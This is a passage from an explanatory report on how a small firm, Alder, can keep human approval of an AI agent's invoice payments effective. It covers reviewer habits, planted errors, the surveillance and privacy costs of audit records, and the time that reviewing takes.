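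- Have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's.
- Have them do some of the work without AI.
- Use a missed planted error as a reason for a break, a rotation or more training.

These ideas come largely from older research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them together on people who approve agents' work. The second idea is easy for Alder to try. The manager could mark 20 invoices "pay" or "hold" before seeing the agent's proposals, and then compare those marks with the proposals.

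### What the records cost

Records that show whether a rule is failing also show how individual employees perform. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that a firm may later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then try to score well on the measure, for instance by refusing more payments to look careful. Reporting only team averages gives little protection in a team as small as Alder's. Alder could promise in writing that missed planted errors won't affect pay or discipline, and show the results to the reviewer first. It would still need an exception for suspected fraud.

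The audit trail also holds other people's data. A sole trader's invoice may include a home address and a personal bank account number, and each stored approval request makes another copy. Alder could mask all but the last four digits of the account number in these copies and keep the full number only in the supplier's record. After three months, it could delete the times at which approvers opened their screens but keep their decisions for the auditors. If it deleted too much, nobody could establish what the approver saw.

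Checking also takes time. Reviewing a sample of 300 outcomes at five minutes each takes 25 hours. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about 17 seconds longer to decide on the fullest request than on the short description, and they rejected about six more legitimate actions in every hundred. If Alder's manager had to approve all 140 invoices a day, the longer requests would add about 40 minutes and eight mistaken refusals, compared with less than six minutes and about one refusal if the schedule sent the manager only 20.
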